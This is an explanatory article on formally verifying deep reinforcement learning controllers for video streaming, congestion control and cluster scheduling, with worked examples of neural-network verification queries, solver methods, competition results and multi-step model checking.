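# Formal verification of deep reinforcement learning controllers in networks and computer systems

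## Learned controllers and the case for proving things about them

Formal verification of deep reinforcement learning controllers uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network will behave when it runs part of a computer system or communication network. Such a controller might pick the resolution for the next few seconds of a video, or set how fast a computer sends data onto the Internet. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these decisions by hand. In the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to make them, and in several published comparisons the networks matched or beat the handwritten rules. But a trained network is a long list of numbers, and an engineer who reads them learns very little about what the controller will do in an untested situation. A verifier is a program that takes the network and a stated requirement, and tries either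 to prove that the requirement holds for every input in a given range or to find an input that breaks it.

### How a learned controller chooses an action

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker by trial and error. At each time step the decision-maker (the "agent" in the literature) observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. The action changes the surroundings, and so it also influences the next state. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy so as to maximize the expected discounted return,

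E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, give the textbook setting, a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action.

The discount factor is important in networking because the consequences of a decision often arrive late. A sender that transmits too fast fills a queue along the path, and packets are lost only later. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) trained a controller with γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward counted, and it never learned a useful policy. With γ = 0.99 it learned quickly.

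In the verification work, a "state" is one complete input to the policy, not the full condition of the network. A sender on the Internet has only its own measurements, not the capacity of the link it is using or the number of other senders sharing it, so the input is usually a short history of those measurements.

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The networks discussed here are mostly feedforward, meaning that values pass only forward, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

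Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, work through a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. With both inputs x and y equal to 1, the calculation runs as follows:

- In the first hidden layer, one neuron computes max(0, x + 2y + 1) = 4 and the other max(0, −5x + y + 2) = max(0, −2) = 0.
- The neuron at zero contributes nothing further, so the second hidden layer computes max(0, −2·4 + 1) = 0 and max(0, 3·4 − 3) = 9.
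- The output is 1·0 − 2·9 = −18.

Two of the four ReLUs output zero here. For every nearby input that leaves the same two at zero and the other two positive, the whole calculation reduces to the linear function −6x − 12y. A ReLU network is made up of such linear pieces, which makes exact reasoning about it possible.

The system still has to turn the neural network's output into an action. A congestion controller can have a single output, where a positive number means "send faster" and a negative one means "send slower". If the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, the neural network has one output per action. During training, the agent usually picks an action at random, using probabilities it is learning, so that it keeps exploring. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) observes that agents in this field mostly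 run deterministically once deployed, taking whichever action scores highest. The verifiers discussed here analyze that deterministic policy.

### The controllers that researchers have examined

Pensieve chooses the quality of streaming video. Streaming services cut a video into chunks of about four seconds and store each chunk at several bitrates. The player requests chunks one at a time and keeps those it has not yet shown in a buffer. A higher bitrate looks better but takes longer to download, and if the buffer runs empty the picture freezes. In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) trained a neural network to pick the next bitrate from six options between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second. Its inputs are the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate, the buffer level, the last bitrate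 chosen and the number of chunks left. The reward is picture quality minus penalties for freezing and for jumps in quality. In their tests, Pensieve's average score on this measure was 12 to 25 percent higher than that of the best existing scheme.

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) presents DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a cluster of servers. DeepRM takes as input the processor time and memory already committed over the next 20 time steps, the needs of the first ten waiting jobs, and a count of the jobs queued behind them. At each step it can start one of the ten or wait. The reward at each step is the sum of −1/T over all unfinished jobs, where T is a job's ideal duration, so maximizing reward lowers the average slowdown (the time from a job's arrival to its completion, divided by T). In simulation, DeepRM matched the standard heuristics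 and often beat them, partly because it had learned to hold back large jobs to keep room for small ones that had not arrived yet.

Aurora, which Jay and colleagues built, handles congestion control, the task of deciding how fast each sender on a shared network should transmit. Sending too fast causes queues and packet loss, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. Aurora observes three quantities over a short history: whether delay is rising or falling, the ratio of current delay to the lowest delay so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Its output a multiplies the sending rate by 1 + 0.025a when a is positive or zero and divides it by 1 − 0.025a when a is negative. An output of −18, as in the toy network above, would divide the rate by 1.45. The reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) cites 93 percent link utilization for Aurora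 on a link with varying capacity, nearly 30 percentage points above CUBIC, Linux's default congestion control algorithm.

Orca, which Abbasloo, Yen and Chao presented in 2020, combines a conventional algorithm with a neural network. The algorithm reacts to each acknowledgement as usual, and at longer intervals the neural network rescales the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit before it must wait for acknowledgements. Like Aurora's neural network, Orca's outputs a continuous number rather than choosing from a fixed set of options.

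### What testing cannot settle

All of these designers tested their controllers, some of them extensively. Tests can expose faults but, as Eliyahu and colleagues point out, they cannot prove that there are none. The version of Aurora that they study has 30 inputs, and testing every combination of just ten values per input would take 10³⁰ runs. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, stress that a verifier can cover infinitely many combinations of input values with a single query.

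Another worry is that designers train controllers in simulators, because learning by trial and error on live traffic is slow and could annoy many users. Pensieve's simulator gets through 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes by leaving out details. For example, it assumes that each download uses all the available bandwidth. Mao and colleagues checked this against real players and found that the assumption fails when the server's transport software slows down after an idle pause, a behavior the operator has to switch off for the simulator to be accurate. They concede that no simulation captures every feature of a real system. DeepRM learned from synthetic jobs on an idealized cluster with a single pool of resources, where every job's duration was known on arrival.

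Aurora's training environment was also small. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes it as one sender, one receiver and one link, mostly with low congestion. Jay and colleagues sampled the link's bandwidth between 1.2 and 6 megabits per second and its latency between 50 and 500 milliseconds. Aurora mostly performed well when they tested it far outside those ranges. It used nearly all of the link at every bandwidth up to 128 megabits per second, more than twenty times the training maximum, but did poorly at a latency of 1 millisecond. The test setup processed real packets, which adds to the delay about a millisecond of noise that the simulator lacked.

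The policy generalized well in almost every condition tested, but nothing in those good results pointed to the bad one. Eliyahu and colleagues add a theoretical reason for caution. The usual guarantees in machine learning assume that a system will meet the same mix of situations in use as in training, and that assumption is false for these controllers. Training on the live network would help but not remove the problem, because routes change and new traffic appears. Jay and colleagues themselves list guarantees outside the training conditions among the things that would make adoption easier.

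A proof over a range of inputs partly avoids this problem. It holds however often each input occurs, so a change in the mix of traffic does not invalidate it as long as the inputs stay within the range. But it cannot certify that the controller is "correct" in general. Landers and Doryab explain that people train a network precisely when they cannot write down the function they want, so there is no complete specification to compare it with. Reinforcement learning does not even have a set of labeled right answers. An engineer can still state specific properties that should hold, for instance that a sender should slow down when packet loss is heavy, and use a verifier to check them.

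### Why these controllers are good candidates

Verifying neural networks is hard in general. The basic problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the work can double with each added neuron. In 2021 Eliyahu and colleagues put the practical ceiling at tens of thousands of neurons, and that was for a single evaluation of the network, whereas a controller acts over and over. Their case for trying anyway rests on the kind of network that people train for computer systems. They collected the sizes of a number of published designs, among them these:

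| System | Task | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | cluster scheduling | 20 |
| Aurora | congestion control | 48 |
| Decima | scheduling of data-processing jobs | 48 |
| Pensieve | video bitrate | 384 |
| NeuroCuts | packet classification | 1,024 |
| AuTO | traffic optimization | 1,200 |

Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that the networks are small because people have already chosen informative inputs for them. An image classifier needs many layers to extract meaningful features from raw pixels, while Aurora receives delay and loss ratios that networking experts selected for their relevance. Zangooei and colleagues make the same argument and add that the controllers also tend to have few possible actions, six in Pensieve's case, which limits the number of cases a verifier has to consider.

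Meaningful inputs also help, arguably more than size does, because they let a network operator's requirements be written as statements that a verifier can check. For Aurora, "the network is in excellent condition" translates directly into constraints on the inputs: delay is close to its minimum and not rising, and every packet is acknowledged. Nobody can write a formula over pixels for "there is a pedestrian here", so verification of image classifiers has mostly dealt with the narrower question of whether tiny changes to one given picture can alter the label. The structure of Aurora's inputs also makes it easier to specify what can happen next. After each decision, its history drops the oldest entry, shifts the rest by one place and adds a new one, so most of the next state follows from the current one.

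The argument has weaknesses. DeepRM has only 20 hidden neurons, but Mao and colleagues report 89,451 adjustable parameters, which with eleven possible actions implies 4,460 inputs. It has so many because it receives its state as an image, with each job drawn as a block of resources over time. Mao and colleagues also tried describing each job with a few numbers, but this performed worse for reasons they say they do not fully understand. The claim about few inputs therefore fits Pensieve and Aurora much better than DeepRM, although DeepRM's inputs do have a clear meaning. Pensieve has a milder problem, because its throughput and download-time inputs depend on each other nonlinearly. Most verifiers cannot express this relationship, so Eliyahu and colleagues had to hold one of the two inputs fixed in their queries. Aurora's original network uses a smooth activation function, the hyperbolic tangent,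 instead of ReLUs, so Eliyahu and colleagues had to replace that function and retrain the network before verifying it.

### The main tools

In 2019, Kazak and colleagues presented Verily, which they described as the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning, and tested it on Pensieve, DeepRM and a congestion controller named Custard. Eliyahu and colleagues developed the approach into whiRL (2021), a platform for checking sequences of decisions, and applied it to Aurora. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) extended whiRL to whiRL 2.0, which can prove properties of runs of any length. C3, first posted in 2024 and later renamed Canopy, added verification to the training of a congestion controller. In 2026, Zangooei and colleagues presented diffRL, which replaces requirements stated around hand-picked input values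 with requirements that compare the policy's actions on two related inputs, over a whole range of inputs at once.

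## Checking a single decision of a neural network

whiRL and diffRL both pass their questions to general-purpose solvers for neural networks. Such a solver looks at one evaluation of the network: given certain limits on the input, can the output ever be one that the engineer wants to rule out? Researchers build questions about a controller's repeated decisions out of this simpler one.

### The verification query

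A verification query consists of a neural network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. The solver determines whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). As Eliyahu and colleagues explain, Q is usually the negation of the engineer's requirement. An answer of UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, so the requirement holds for every input that meets P. An answer of SAT comes with a specific input that violates the requirement.

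The toy network from the previous section is small enough to check by hand. With its inputs relabeled x₁ and x₂ and its output y, it computes:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(−5x₁ + x₂ + 2)
- g₁ = ReLU(−2h₁ + h₂ + 1) and g₂ = ReLU(3h₁ + h₂ − 3)
- y = g₁ − 2g₂

Let P be the condition that both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that y adjusts a sending rate as Aurora's output does. The requirement "y is at most 5" then means that no single decision raises the rate by more than 12.5 percent. Q is the negation of this requirement, y > 5. The answer is UNSAT, because y never exceeds 4 when P holds. If the requirement were "y is at most 3" instead, the answer would be SAT, and the solver could return the input (−0.3, −0.5). For that input, h₁ = 0, h₂ = 3, g₁ = 4 and g₂ = 0, so y = 4.

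### Why an exact answer exists but may take long to find

Fixing which neurons are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero) reduces the network to one of its linear pieces, and that pattern occurs when the input satisfies a set of linear inequalities. If P and Q are also linear, checking one pattern is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A solver could therefore always reach an exact answer by checking the patterns one at a time.

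But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. The toy network has 16, but only ten occur for inputs in the square. Aurora's 48 neurons allow about 280 trillion. More efficient methods skip most of these patterns, but because the problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

The problem is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to set each variable to 0 (false) or 1 (true) so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. An output that starts at 1 and subtracts one such neuron per clause therefore reaches 1 only when every clause is true. A second output adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all variables. This expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so requiring the sum to be at most 0 rules out inputs between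 0 and 1. The query asks for an input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so answering it solves the puzzle.

With v variables and m clauses, the construction takes m + 2v hidden neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 test problems of this kind and size, which Edoardo Manino made to catch bugs in solvers. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the right answers are known in advance. Controllers do not normally contain such puzzles, and solvers often need far less time than the worst case suggests.

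### Interval bounds

Many solvers start by working out a range for every neuron. Landers and Doryab give the rules. For a weighted sum, take the least and the most favorable endpoint of each term. For an activation function that never decreases, apply the function to both endpoints. On the toy network this interval bound propagation runs as follows:

- The input to h₁ lies in [−2, 4] and the input to h₂ in [−4, 8], so h₁ lies in [0, 4] and h₂ in [0, 8].
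- The input to g₁ lies in [−7, 9] and the input to g₂ in [−3, 17], so g₁ lies in [0, 9] and g₂ in [0, 17].
- The output y lies between 0 − 2·17 = −34 and 9 − 2·0 = 9.

This proves that y is below 10, but does not show whether y can exceed 5. The bound of 9 is too high because the calculation treats g₁ and g₂ as if they were independent. For y to reach 9, h₂ would have to be 8 in the formula for g₁ and at most 3 in the formula for g₂.

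Landers and Doryab call a method like this sound but not complete, because everything it proves is true but some true statements are beyond what it can prove. A complete method always reaches a definite yes or no, given enough time. Solvers become complete by splitting the problem into cases, and they differ mainly in when they split and how they handle each case.

### SMT solvers: splitting only when necessary

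SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, an SMT method for ReLU networks, in 2017. Its successor Marabou followed in 2019 and is the solver inside whiRL. Reluplex builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, and puts off splitting for as long as possible:

1. Give each neuron two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. Write down the weighted sums, P and Q as linear constraints, and ignore for now that each ReLU links its two variables.
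2. Look for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If there are none, answer UNSAT.
3. If there are, check the ignored links. If all of them hold, answer SAT. If one fails, change one of its two values to repair it and return to step 2.
4. If the same link keeps failing, split on it: solve one problem in which the neuron is on and another in which it is off.

For the query y > 5, step 2 might produce h₁ = 0, h₂ = 8, g₁ = 9 and g₂ = 0, which gives y = 9. But the input to g₂ is then 5, so g₂ should also be 5. Suppose repairs fail and the solver splits on g₂.

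With g₂ off, 3h₁ + h₂ is at most 3. Since h₁ is never negative, h₂ is at most 3 and the input to g₁ is at most 4. So y is at most 4, which contradicts y > 5.

With g₂ on, 3h₁ + h₂ is at least 3, and the solver may have to split again, on g₁. If g₁ is off, y = −2g₂, which is never positive. If g₁ is on, y = 7 − 8h₁ − h₂. Because h₂ is at least 3 − 3h₁, y is at most 4 − 5h₁, and so at most 4. Every branch ends in a contradiction, so the answer is UNSAT. The solver needed three cases instead of sixteen and never had to split on h₁ or h₂.

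NeuralSAT, a more recent solver from George Mason University, adds conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on and off choices leads to a contradiction, the solver records the reason so the search can skip other branches that would fail in the same way.

### Mixed-integer programming: one binary variable per undecided ReLU

The second approach hands the whole query to an optimizer such as Gurobi, a commercial product that also does many industrial planning jobs. Suppose a neuron computes r = max(0, z), and interval bounds show that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A variable δ that may only be 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is on:

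r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ uδ, r ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces r = z, and setting δ = 0 forces r = 0. For g₂, whose input lies between −3 and 17, the last two constraints are g₂ ≤ 17δ and g₂ ≤ 3h₁ + h₂ − 3δ. A neuron whose input range does not cross zero needs no binary variable. For example, if the query restricted x₁ to between 0.8 and 1, the input to h₂ would be at most −1, so the encoding could replace h₂ with zero.

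The optimizer first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For the toy network, the largest y in this relaxed problem is 99/16, or about 6.19, which is tighter than the interval bound of 9 but still above 5. The optimizer then picks a binary variable and tries both values. With g₁ off, y is at most 0, and with g₁ on, the relaxed maximum is 4. Both are below 5, which settles the query. An optimizer can also maximize y directly, which shows how much margin the requirement has.

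### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Solving thousands of linear programs is slow. Alpha-Beta-CROWN, the most successful solver in recent competitions, computes its bounds with simpler arithmetic. It encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines and carries these lines through the network, so the output lies between two linear functions of the input (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). The extreme values of these linear functions over a box of inputs are easy to compute.

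A ReLU with input z between l and u lies below the line that joins (l, 0) to (u, u). It also lies above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. In the toy network, g₁ is therefore at most (9/16)(−2h₁ + h₂ + 8), and g₂ is at least α(3h₁ + h₂ − 3). The choice α = 9/32 makes the h₂ terms cancel:

y ≤ (9/16)(−2h₁ + h₂ + 8) − (9/16)(3h₁ + h₂ − 3) = (9/16)(11 − 5h₁) ≤ 99/16.

This is the same 6.19 that the linear program gave, but computing it did not require solving a linear program. The interval method could not find this value because it ignores that g₁ and g₂ share h₂. The "alpha" in the solver's name refers to these slopes, which the solver tunes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

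If the bound does not settle the query, the solver branches on whether a neuron is on or off. If g₁ is on, it equals −2h₁ + h₂ + 1 exactly, and α = 1/2 gives y ≤ 4 − 5h₁ ≤ 4. If g₁ is off, y cannot be positive. Splitting on g₂ first would have left the bound at 6.19 when g₂ is on, so the choice of neuron affects how long the search takes. The "beta" refers to how the solver builds these assumptions into the bounds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Beta-CROWN* that this made the search up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

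For networks with few inputs, the solver can split the input box into pieces instead. When x₁ is between 0 and 1, h₂ is at most 3, and plain interval bounds give y ≤ 4. This settles half of the square, so only the other half needs further splitting. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

### Choosing between actions, and functions other than ReLU

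The toy network has a single output, but a controller like Pensieve has one for each bitrate and takes the action with the highest score. "The highest score" is not a linear function of the outputs. However, once the query names the winner, the condition becomes a set of linear inequalities. Suppose Pensieve must not pick its top bitrate, action 6, when the buffer is nearly empty. Then Q says that action 6 wins:

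y₆ ≥ y₁, y₆ ≥ y₂, y₆ ≥ y₃, y₆ ≥ y₄ and y₆ ≥ y₅.

The opposite requirement, that the controller must pick action 1, takes more work to check. Its negation is that at least one of the other five scores is at least as high as y₁. The engineer can pose this as five separate queries, one for each score, or as one query that joins the five conditions with "or". Either is manageable with six actions.

Networks trained to output probabilities usually end in a softmax, which turns the scores into exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ). Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a query about which action is most probable can omit it and compare the raw scores. A query about the probabilities themselves, such as whether action 6 ever gets more than 90 percent, cannot be reduced to linear inequalities on the scores, because each probability depends on the exponentials of all the scores.

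Aurora's original network uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Interval bounds work on tanh without any change because it never decreases. But the on/off encoding behind Reluplex and mixed-integer programming does not apply, because tanh is curved everywhere and no finite number of straight pieces reproduces it exactly. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore had to retrain Aurora.

Bound propagation can still enclose tanh between straight lines, but splitting works less well. Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it exactly linear on both sides, whereas a piece of tanh stays curved after any number of splits. The gap between the lines therefore shrinks but never closes, and the solver may never settle a requirement that holds with no margin. Tanh also has no obvious place to split. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) compute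 good splitting points in advance and store them in a table for the solver to look up.

### The solvers in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared solvers since 2020 and now runs them all on equally priced cloud machines. A correct answer within the time limit earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, who develop Alpha-Beta-CROWN, note in *Clip-and-Verify* that it won every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in July 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools were converging on bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, and the 2026 results fit this trend.

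Two of the test sets are especially informative about controllers. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 neural networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. NN4Sys consists of neural networks for computer systems, including five that choose video bitrates. The table shows how many queries some of the thirteen tools settled in 2026.

| Tool | Overall score | ACAS Xu (of 186) | NN4Sys (of 194) |
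|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 186 | 194 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 186 | 184 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 186 | 163 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 183 | 121 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 177 | 31 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 92 | 26 |

ACAS Xu also shows some of the progress since Reluplex. Kaulen and colleagues recall that verification times originally ranged from seconds to days and that some queries never finished, whereas the 2025 competition limited each query to 116 seconds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the requirement with linear bounds, first plain and then with tuned slopes, but never splits. It settled about half of the ACAS Xu queries, so the other half is roughly what splitting contributes. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding tool write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months.

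The NN4Sys results are encouraging for controller verification, but the test set's organizers simplified the networks and requirements to suit the competition. No tool found a counterexample in the test set, so it mostly measures the ability to prove that requirements hold.

The ranking does not show that bound propagation is always the best choice for a controller. Li and colleagues, who develop a rival tool, argue that SMT and mixed-integer methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, but networks with a few dozen neurons need less of that scaling. Alpha-Beta-CROWN itself uses mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks, after tightening the ranges with its own bounds. Marabou, the solver used in much of the networking work, is missing from the 2025 and 2026 rankings because it did not enter. Zangooei and colleagues designed diffRL's queries so that all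 three kinds of solver can run them, which allows a direct comparison on controllers.

The standard file format for queries has also improved. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can describe requirements that involve several evaluations of the same network, which the first version could not. Such requirements are needed to check a controller that acts repeatedly.

### How far to trust the answer

A SAT answer is easy to check because anyone can feed the counterexample to the network and look at the output. But in 2025 the competition's organizers found that rounding differences made some counterexamples break a requirement on one machine and not on another. In 2026 they tightened the rules so that only a counterexample that breaks the requirement exactly, in a fixed reference setup, can overturn another tool's UNSAT answer.

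An UNSAT answer is harder to check because it reports only that a long search found no solution, and solvers have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organizers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and one from Alpha-Beta-CROWN. To guard against such errors, a solver can output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For linear constraints, this proof can be very short. In the last case of the SMT example, y = 7 − 8h₁ − h₂. Adding the constraint 3h₁ + h₂ ≥ 3 to five times h₁ ≥ 0 gives 8h₁ + h₂ ≥ 3, so y ≤ 4. The checker needs only the multipliers 1 and 5 to confirm that y > 5 is impossible. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker on this principle and proved the checker itself sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. The competition does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term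 goal.

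## Following the controller over several steps

A query about a single evaluation does not account for the effect of a controller's output on its next input. The solver may therefore return an input that the running system never reaches, and the query cannot find faults that exist only over a series of decisions. Eliyahu and colleagues give the example of a video player on a fast connection, where requesting one chunk at low quality may not matter but requesting the whole video at low quality does. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that a policy can be robust to small input errors at every step and still lead the system into an unsafe state, because errors compound over a long run.

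A very small controller is enough to show how the multi-step methods work. It sees two delay measurements, the previous one p and the current one c, both scaled to between 0 and 1. Its output is

y = 0.6 − p + c.

As with Aurora, a positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. The controller is flawed because it speeds up most when the delay has just risen and slows down only when the delay has just dropped sharply. Suppose an engineer requires that y never fall below −0.3, so that no single decision cuts the rate too much. Suppose also that every connection starts with both delays at 0. A single-evaluation query returns the input (1, 0), where y = −0.4, but does not show whether a connection that starts at (0, 0) can reach that input.

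### The transition system

Kazak and colleagues designed Verily to answer such questions with model checking, a technique for exploring what a system can do over time, and whiRL follows the same design. The engineer describes the controller and its surroundings together as a transition system, which has four parts:

- The state space S contains every possible input to the policy. In the example it is the square of all pairs (p, c) between 0 and 1, so it has infinitely many states.
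- The predicate I(x) is true if a run can start in state x. Here it is true only for (0, 0).
- The transition relation T(x, x′) is true if x′ can follow x once the policy has acted and the environment has responded. In the example, the current delay becomes the previous one and a new measurement d arrives, so (p, c) can lead to (c, d) for any d between 0 and 1.
- Another predicate expresses the requirement. For a safety property, which says that something bad never happens, B(x) is true in the bad states. For a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens, G(x) is true in the good states. Both can refer to the network's output, because the state determines it. In the example, B(x) is the condition y < −0.3.

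One state can have many successors even though the policy is deterministic, because the environment can respond in different ways.

The right choice of I depends on the system. For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues allow a run to start in any state, because a congestion controller must work under whatever conditions follow a route change or another sender's departure. For Pensieve, a run starts after the player has downloaded one chunk at the default bitrate, with the rest of the history set to zero.

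Pensieve also shows how an action affects the next state. Its transition relation shifts the history by one place, lowers the number of remaining chunks by one, and requires the "last bitrate" input to equal the bitrate the network just chose. The size of the last chunk must also match that choice. In DeepRM, starting a job removes it from the queue and marks the resources it needs as occupied.

### Searching for a bad state

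In principle, a program could explore the whole transition system and look for a bad state that it can reach from an initial one. With infinitely many states, this is usually hopeless. Bounded model checking considers only runs of up to k states. For a safety property, the solver looks for states x₁, …, xₖ that satisfy

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In words, the run starts in an initial state, every state can follow the one before it, and at least one state is bad. The number k counts states, so k = 2 means a single transition.

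For the two-delay controller, the search goes as follows:

- With k = 1, the only run is (0, 0), where y = 0.6. The answer is UNSAT.
- With k = 2, the second state is (0, d), where y = 0.6 + d. This is at least 0.6, so the answer is again UNSAT.
- With k = 3, the third state is (d, e), where y = 0.6 − d + e. This is below −0.3 whenever d exceeds e by more than 0.9, so the answer is SAT. The solver could return the run (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), with outputs 0.6, 1.6 and −0.4.

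In this run the delay jumps to its maximum and then clears, and the controller responds to the improvement by slowing down. An UNSAT answer covers only runs of up to k states, so the search at k = 2 missed this fault. Proofs for runs of any length need the techniques described in the next section. Kazak and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and raising it as time permits.

### A transition relation that allows too much

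Nobody can write down exactly how the Internet will respond when one sender changes its rate. When the exact relation is too complex, Eliyahu and colleagues deliberately over-approximate the real system, so T includes every transition that can really happen but may include others. If no run of the over-approximation breaks the requirement, no real run does either, so proofs remain valid. However, a counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it uses a transition that cannot occur.

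Suppose the delay on a particular link never changes by more than 0.5 between two measurements. Then p − c is at most 0.5 and y is at least 0.1, so the requirement holds on this link. But the T defined above lets the delay change freely, so the solver still returns (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), which is spurious because this link cannot produce it. If the engineer had only required y to stay at or above −0.5, the solver would have found no violation under this T, and the result would also have held for the real link. It is more serious for T to leave out a transition that can happen, because an UNSAT answer may then be wrong.

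A SAT answer is harder to interpret over several steps than for a single evaluation because the counterexample may be spurious. Running the network on each state of the counterexample confirms the outputs, but someone who knows the environment has to judge whether its responses are realistic. The model of Aurora fixes the older part of the history and ties the newest entry to the controller's output through the sending rate, but it is permissive because it doesn't model which delays and losses the link can produce.

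Over-approximation can also speed up a proof. In whiRL 2.0, the user can mark inputs that seem irrelevant to a requirement, and the tool lets them take any value. Amir and colleagues suggest this for the older half of Aurora's ten-step history. If the requirement still holds, the engineer also learns that only the five most recent measurements matter for it. If the solver finds a spurious counterexample, whiRL 2.0 goes back to the full query.

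### Liveness and cycles

Some faults consist of something never happening, such as a sender that never speeds up on an empty link. A finite run cannot normally establish such a fault, because the right action might still come later. But if the run returns to a state it has already visited, it can go round the same loop forever. The liveness query therefore searches for a cycle without a good state:

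I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁),

where ¬ means "not".

Suppose the two-delay controller should eventually slow down if the delay stays at its maximum, and runs can start in any state. A state is then not good if both delays are 1 and y is not negative. At (1, 1) the output is 0.6, so this state is not good, and another measurement of 1 leads back to it. This loop makes the query satisfiable with k = 2, which means the controller can keep speeding up forever on a fully congested link.

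Checking a loop that consists of one repeated state takes only one evaluation of the network. Kazak and colleagues used such a loop to check whether Custard could get stuck at a rate far below the link's capacity. They searched for a history with a constant sending rate, a matching rate of acknowledgements, no loss and constant delay, for which the controller would leave its rate unchanged. The next history could then be identical, and the controller could stay at that rate forever. Eliyahu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on Verily, later noted that all of Verily's published results amounted to one-shot checks of this kind, because the paths and cycles were as short as possible.

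Longer loops require more evaluations of the controller, but if the controller stores a history, only some loops are possible. If Aurora alternates between two states, its ten-step history must alternate between two sets of three measurements, a, b, a, b and so on, and the history in the next state must be b, a, b, a and so on. The solver then has only six numbers to choose instead of 30. In a loop of three states, the history must repeat every three entries.

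The cycle query can miss violations however large k is, because with infinitely many states a run can go on forever without reaching a good state or repeating any state. For example, if the delay on a link always moves halfway towards 1, successive measurements are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. The two-delay controller keeps speeding up, since y stays above 0.6 once the delay begins to rise. But no state recurs, so the cycle query is UNSAT for every k. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that bounded model checking cannot detect such violations.

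### Bounded liveness and the chunk countdown

In Pensieve, the count of remaining chunks falls by one at every step, so the system can never return to an earlier state. The cycle query would therefore be UNSAT even for a controller that streamed every video at the lowest quality, and this result could be mistaken for proof that the controller performs well.

Eliyahu and colleagues therefore use a weaker notion that they call bounded liveness. The query drops the cycle and only requires that the run contain no good state from some chosen position l onwards:

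I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

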